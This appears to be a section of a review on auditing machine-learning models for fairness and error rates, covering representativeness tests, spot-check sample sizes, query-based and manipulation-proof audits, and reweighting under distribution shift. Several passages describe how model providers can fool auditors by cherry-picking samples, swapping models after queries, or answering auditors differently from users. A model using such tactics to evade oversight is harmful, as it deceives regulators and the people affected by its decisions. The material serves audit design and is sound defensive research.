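*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement with three parties. The developer discloses part of its data, an auditor computes the metric on that part, and a supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator, can demand the full dataset to check whether the disclosed part was representative. The authority can use two-sample tests, which measure how far apart two sets of records are.

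The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at one variable, such as age. For every age, it compares the share of patients at or below that age in the two datasets, and its result is the largest difference. A Wasserstein test uses the transport distance from the earlier section on moving data points, so it also takes account of how far apart the ages are. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs a similarity score for every pair of records and combines three averages:

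MMD² = similarity within the sample + similarity within the full data − 2 × similarity between them

If both sets come from the same population, a record resembles records in the other set as much as records in its own, so the result is close to zero.

Even if the developer draws the sample honestly, these distances will differ from zero by chance. To allow for this, the authority can draw many random samples of the same size from the full data and measure how far each is from the full data. It then flags the developer's sample if its distance is greater than 95% of the distances for the random samples. Such a test will flag one in twenty honestly drawn samples, and an authority that runs four tests may flag up to a fifth of them.

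The size of the sample limits what a test can detect. Suppose 20% of the developer's 10,000 patients are over 75, but only 6.7% of the sample are (100 of 1,500). The two age distributions differ by 13.3 points at age 75. With 1,500 records, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags any difference above about 1.36/√1,500, or 3.5 points, so it easily detects the shortage. With 100 records, the threshold is 13.6 points, and the test would often miss the shortage. Tests on many features at once need even more data, because even two honestly drawn samples then contain few closely matching records.

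Lafargue and colleagues found that samples chosen to look compliant can sometimes pass representativeness tests. A pass therefore shows only that the test found no difference on the variables it compared. For example, a test on age cannot detect that a sample with the right mix of ages contains too few of the model's mistakes.

An authority with the full data can calculate the model's error rate directly, without a test. The test helps only to determine whether the developer chose its sample fairly.

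### How many records a spot check needs

An auditor who cannot process all the data can draw records at random and check the model's answers on them. How many it needs depends on the error it wants to detect. Suppose the reported rate is 15%, and the auditor wants at most a 5% risk of rejecting it if it is true and a 5% risk of accepting it if the true rate is 20%. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the required number is

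n = (1.645 × (√(0.15 × 0.85) + √(0.20 × 0.80)) / 0.05)² ≈ 620

The auditor rejects the reported figure if it finds 108 or more errors among the 620 records. It would expect 93 errors if the true error rate were 15% and 124 if it were 20%. If the true rate is 17%, the auditor will reject the figure about 40% of the time, so a check of this size cannot settle such cases.

Telling 20% from 22% with the same risks of error takes about 4,500 records, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. A question about a small group can also require a larger random sample. If it concerns patients over 75, the auditor needs 620 patients of that age, or about 3,100 random draws if they make up 20% of the records. The auditor can avoid the extra draws by sampling each age group separately. Comparing two groups takes more records than testing one, with about 1,300 needed from each group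 to distinguish equal approval rates of 20% from rates of 20% and 15%.

Even so, 620 records is less than half the number the developer supplied in this example. Drawing them at random makes them more informative than the developer's records, provided that the auditor draws from a complete list and can trust the answers recorded as correct.

### What each safeguard requires

| Safeguard | Access the auditor needs | What can still go wrong |
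|---|---|---|
| Compute the metric on the full data | Every record, with the model's answer and the correct one | The developer's records may be incomplete or wrong |
| Draw the sample | A complete list, and the details of the records drawn | Sampling error, especially in small groups |
| Fix the sampling rule in advance | Proof that the developer followed the rule | The rule may favour a period or place where the model does well |
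| Query the model directly | A working connection to the model | The model may answer auditors differently, or change later |
| Ask for worst-case figures beside the average | The submitted sample and the attributes of each record | The sample may lack the cases on which the model fails |

A rule such as "all patients admitted in March" removes the developer's discretion only if nobody has already tested the model month by month. It is safer if the developer hands over a complete list before the auditor supplies the random numbers. For a similar reason, Arena does not let a developer withdraw a public model once testing has begun.

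Worst-case figures require the least access. In the example, the model might err on 50 of the 100 older patients and 175 of the 1,400 younger ones, which gives the reported 15%. Separate error rates for each age group would reveal the 50% error rate among older patients, and so would a worst-case figure such as α*, the smallest share of the population on which the loss stays tolerable. But if the developer had left errors at every age out of the sample, all these figures would be too low.

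### Auditors who query the model

An auditor with direct access to a model can choose its own test cases, but the company may replace the model afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate remains accurate for every model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. They study demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a favourable decision.

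Random queries estimate this difference well but may not prevent the company from changing it afterward. If an auditor queries a random 1,000 of the 2,000 people in a group, the company could later switch to a model that gives the same decisions for those 1,000 but changes the group's approval rate by up to 50 points.

Well-chosen queries can do better when the auditor knows what kind of model the company uses. If a lender approves everyone above some credit score, the auditor needs only 11 queries to find the cut-off among 2,000 applicants with different scores, and so learn every decision, because each query halves the remaining possibilities. Yan and Zhang found a method that needs the fewest queries in the worst case for any finite family of models, but it takes too much computation to use.

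This advantage disappears for very flexible models. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model can fit any set of labels, no query strategy beats random sampling, because the model's answer for one person gives no information about its answers for anyone else. They argue that regulators therefore need more than query access to a model.

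Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room for change remains. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have an approval rate of 50%. A company could create the greatest possible disparity by reversing 1,000 decisions, rejecting the approved half of one group and approving the rejected half of the other. An auditor who checks B of those decisions fixes them, so the disparity can still reach

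(1,000 − B) / 1,000

With 200 queries, that is 80 points. This assumes that the company doesn't care about accuracy and can fit any pattern. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the changes were smaller. More queries reduced the changes but did not eliminate them.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses queries that combine one person from each protected group, so an auditor can measure fairness without reconstructing the company's model.

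#### Checking the answers

A company may also give auditors different answers from the ones its users get. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes that the auditor compare the answers with correct labels it has collected itself, and treat too many disagreements as a warning. The labels have to be private, because a company that knows them can find answers that pass both the fairness test and the accuracy test, if such answers exist.

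The experiments used photographs of faces and US census records, with between 100 and 5,000 queries. When the task was to recognise a smile, the disparity that a company could hide fell to zero as the number of queries grew. In the other three settings, a company could always hide some of it. Honest models recognise smiles with similar accuracy, so the auditor can set a strict limit on disagreements. On harder tasks, honest models make many mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate more disagreements.

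Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, instead hide which answers count. Their protocol has three steps:

1. the auditor and the company agree on a large pool of records,
2. the company commits to the model's answer for every record in the pool, and
3. the auditor retrieves the answers for a random part of the pool, using encryption that prevents the company from learning which part.

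The auditor also includes a few check records for which it already knows the model's real answers, perhaps from the public version of the service. Secrecy matters because a few altered answers can change the result. In an audit of 400 records split equally between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a disparity of one percentage point.

The researchers calculated the chance of catching a company that hides half of its disparity. With 50 check records, the hidden selection raised that chance from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data on reoffending. The chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8% on a collection of tweets, where the smaller group made up 8% of the pool and the disparity was under one point.

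The chance of detection roughly doubled in many of the paper's tests, but this assumes that the company wants to be confident of passing a hidden audit. To be confident, it needs a safety margin, which by the paper's formula exceeds the permitted disparity in all seven settings. The calculation therefore assumes that the company removes the whole disparity instead of half, which doubles the share of altered answers. A company willing to risk failing could alter fewer. The more dependable benefit of secrecy is that a company can no longer be sure of passing.

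#### What the law provides

According to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, EU laws including the AI Act and the Digital Services Act increasingly require outside assessments. Lafargue and colleagues cite Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to identify risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. That duty applies to the provider's own conduct and does not by itself let an auditor choose the records. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that regulators usually must announce an audit in advance, which gives a company time to prepare.

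A right of access also has to work in practice. Researchers who studied Facebook through a data-sharing programme later learned that the company had given them faulty data. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite X, which the European Commission fined €120 million, as a case where a company did not provide required access at all.

### Honest samples from the wrong population

A sample can be misleading unintentionally. For example, the developer's 1,500 records might all come from a clinic that treats few older patients. If the error rates within each age group are typical, the auditor can correct for this by reweighting the records by age, as in the first section's hospital example. Doing so raises the estimated error rate from 15% to 20%.

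With dozens of features, many different sets of weights match the target population. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, choose the set with the smallest KL divergence from equal weights. This keeps the estimate from depending on a few heavily weighted records. The method needs labelled records from the original population but only unlabelled ones from the target, and it works as follows:

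1. sort each feature, and the model's own predictions, into ten bins,
2. measure the share of the target population in each bin,
3. find the most even weights that give the labelled sample the same shares, and
4. compute the model's weighted error.

The weights are an exponential tilt in which a combination of the bin indicators replaces the loss. The search has one unknown per matched quantity, regardless of the number of records, and took about five seconds on average in the researchers' tests.

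They prove that

error of the estimate ≤ disagreement gap + best combined error

Two models of the chosen type may disagree at different rates in the target population and in the reweighted sample. The disagreement gap is the largest such difference over all pairs of models. It is zero if the matched features can describe every possible pattern of disagreement.

Matching averages alone may not achieve this. Suppose half the target population has a test reading of −2 and half has +2, while half the reweighted sample has −1 and half has +1. Both averages are 0, but two models with cut-offs at 1.5 and 2.5 disagree on half of the target population and on no one in the sample. Sorting readings into bins helps in such cases, but for the decision-tree models in the experiments it only approximates the theorem's condition.

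The best combined error is the lowest total error a single model could have on the two populations. It is large if the same symptoms indicate different diseases in each. An auditor cannot calculate it without correct answers from the target population, so they can use the guarantee to understand when the method works, but not to certify a particular estimate.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on tables of income, credit and health data, creating 292 shifts by splitting the data on one feature at a time. The method's estimates were off by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the closest earlier method. Its advantage grew when the researchers also changed how common each label was. For the shifts that raised the model's error most, by 27 to 34 points, the new method was off by 6.4 points and the other methods by 22 to 31. Matching the model's predictions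 probably helps because they carry some information about the missing labels. For each kind of shift, the earlier method was slightly more accurate in one of the four severity ranges.

They also used the weights to adapt the model, which improved its performance by 6% to 18% under the second kind of shift. Adapting it on labelled records from the target population improved it by 37% to 50%, so an auditor who can obtain some labels from that population should do so. Reweighting also assumes that the records within each bin are typical, which an auditor has no reason to believe if the developer may have selected them by outcome.

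### When the records changed but the people did not

Reweighting also fails if the difference comes from how the data was recorded. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In one scenario, users listen less and are more likely to leave. In another, a fault in joining two data tables sets the recorded activity of half the users to zero, although their behaviour hasn't changed.

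The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers it finds with the share of its warnings that are right. The table gives the average error of three estimates. The first assumes no change, the second reweights the old users to match the new data, and the third assumes that the recorded features have changed but each user's outcome has not.

| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Moved features |
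|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting is nearly exact in the first scenario and worse than doing nothing in the second. After the fault, many zeros belong to active users, but reweighting gives extra weight to old users who really were inactive and so were more likely to leave. When both changes occur, assuming no change gives the smallest error of the three.

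Leest and colleagues therefore treat the two causes separately. They reproduce the fault in old, labelled data by blanking the same fields at the same rate, and compute weights only from fields the fault did not affect. They then run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. With missing data in the subscriber example, the average error in estimating the F1 score was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for ordinary reweighting and 0.11 for no correction. Their method was usually the most accurate on other datasets too, but when data were missing from the loan-default records, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score.

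The researchers introduced the faults themselves, and in the main tests they assumed that the analyst had identified them all. When four faults occurred together, estimates improved as the analyst identified more of them. The history of the data is therefore as important to an auditor as the distributions. A laboratory result may be blank because the doctor ordered no test or because the hospital's systems failed to transfer the result, and each case needs a different correction.

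Neither correction accounts for a change that does not appear in the recorded features. In a twelve-week trial on the subscriber data, the model's performance fell sharply in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. The combined method did not detect the fall, and the outcomes that would have revealed it took 37 days to arrive.
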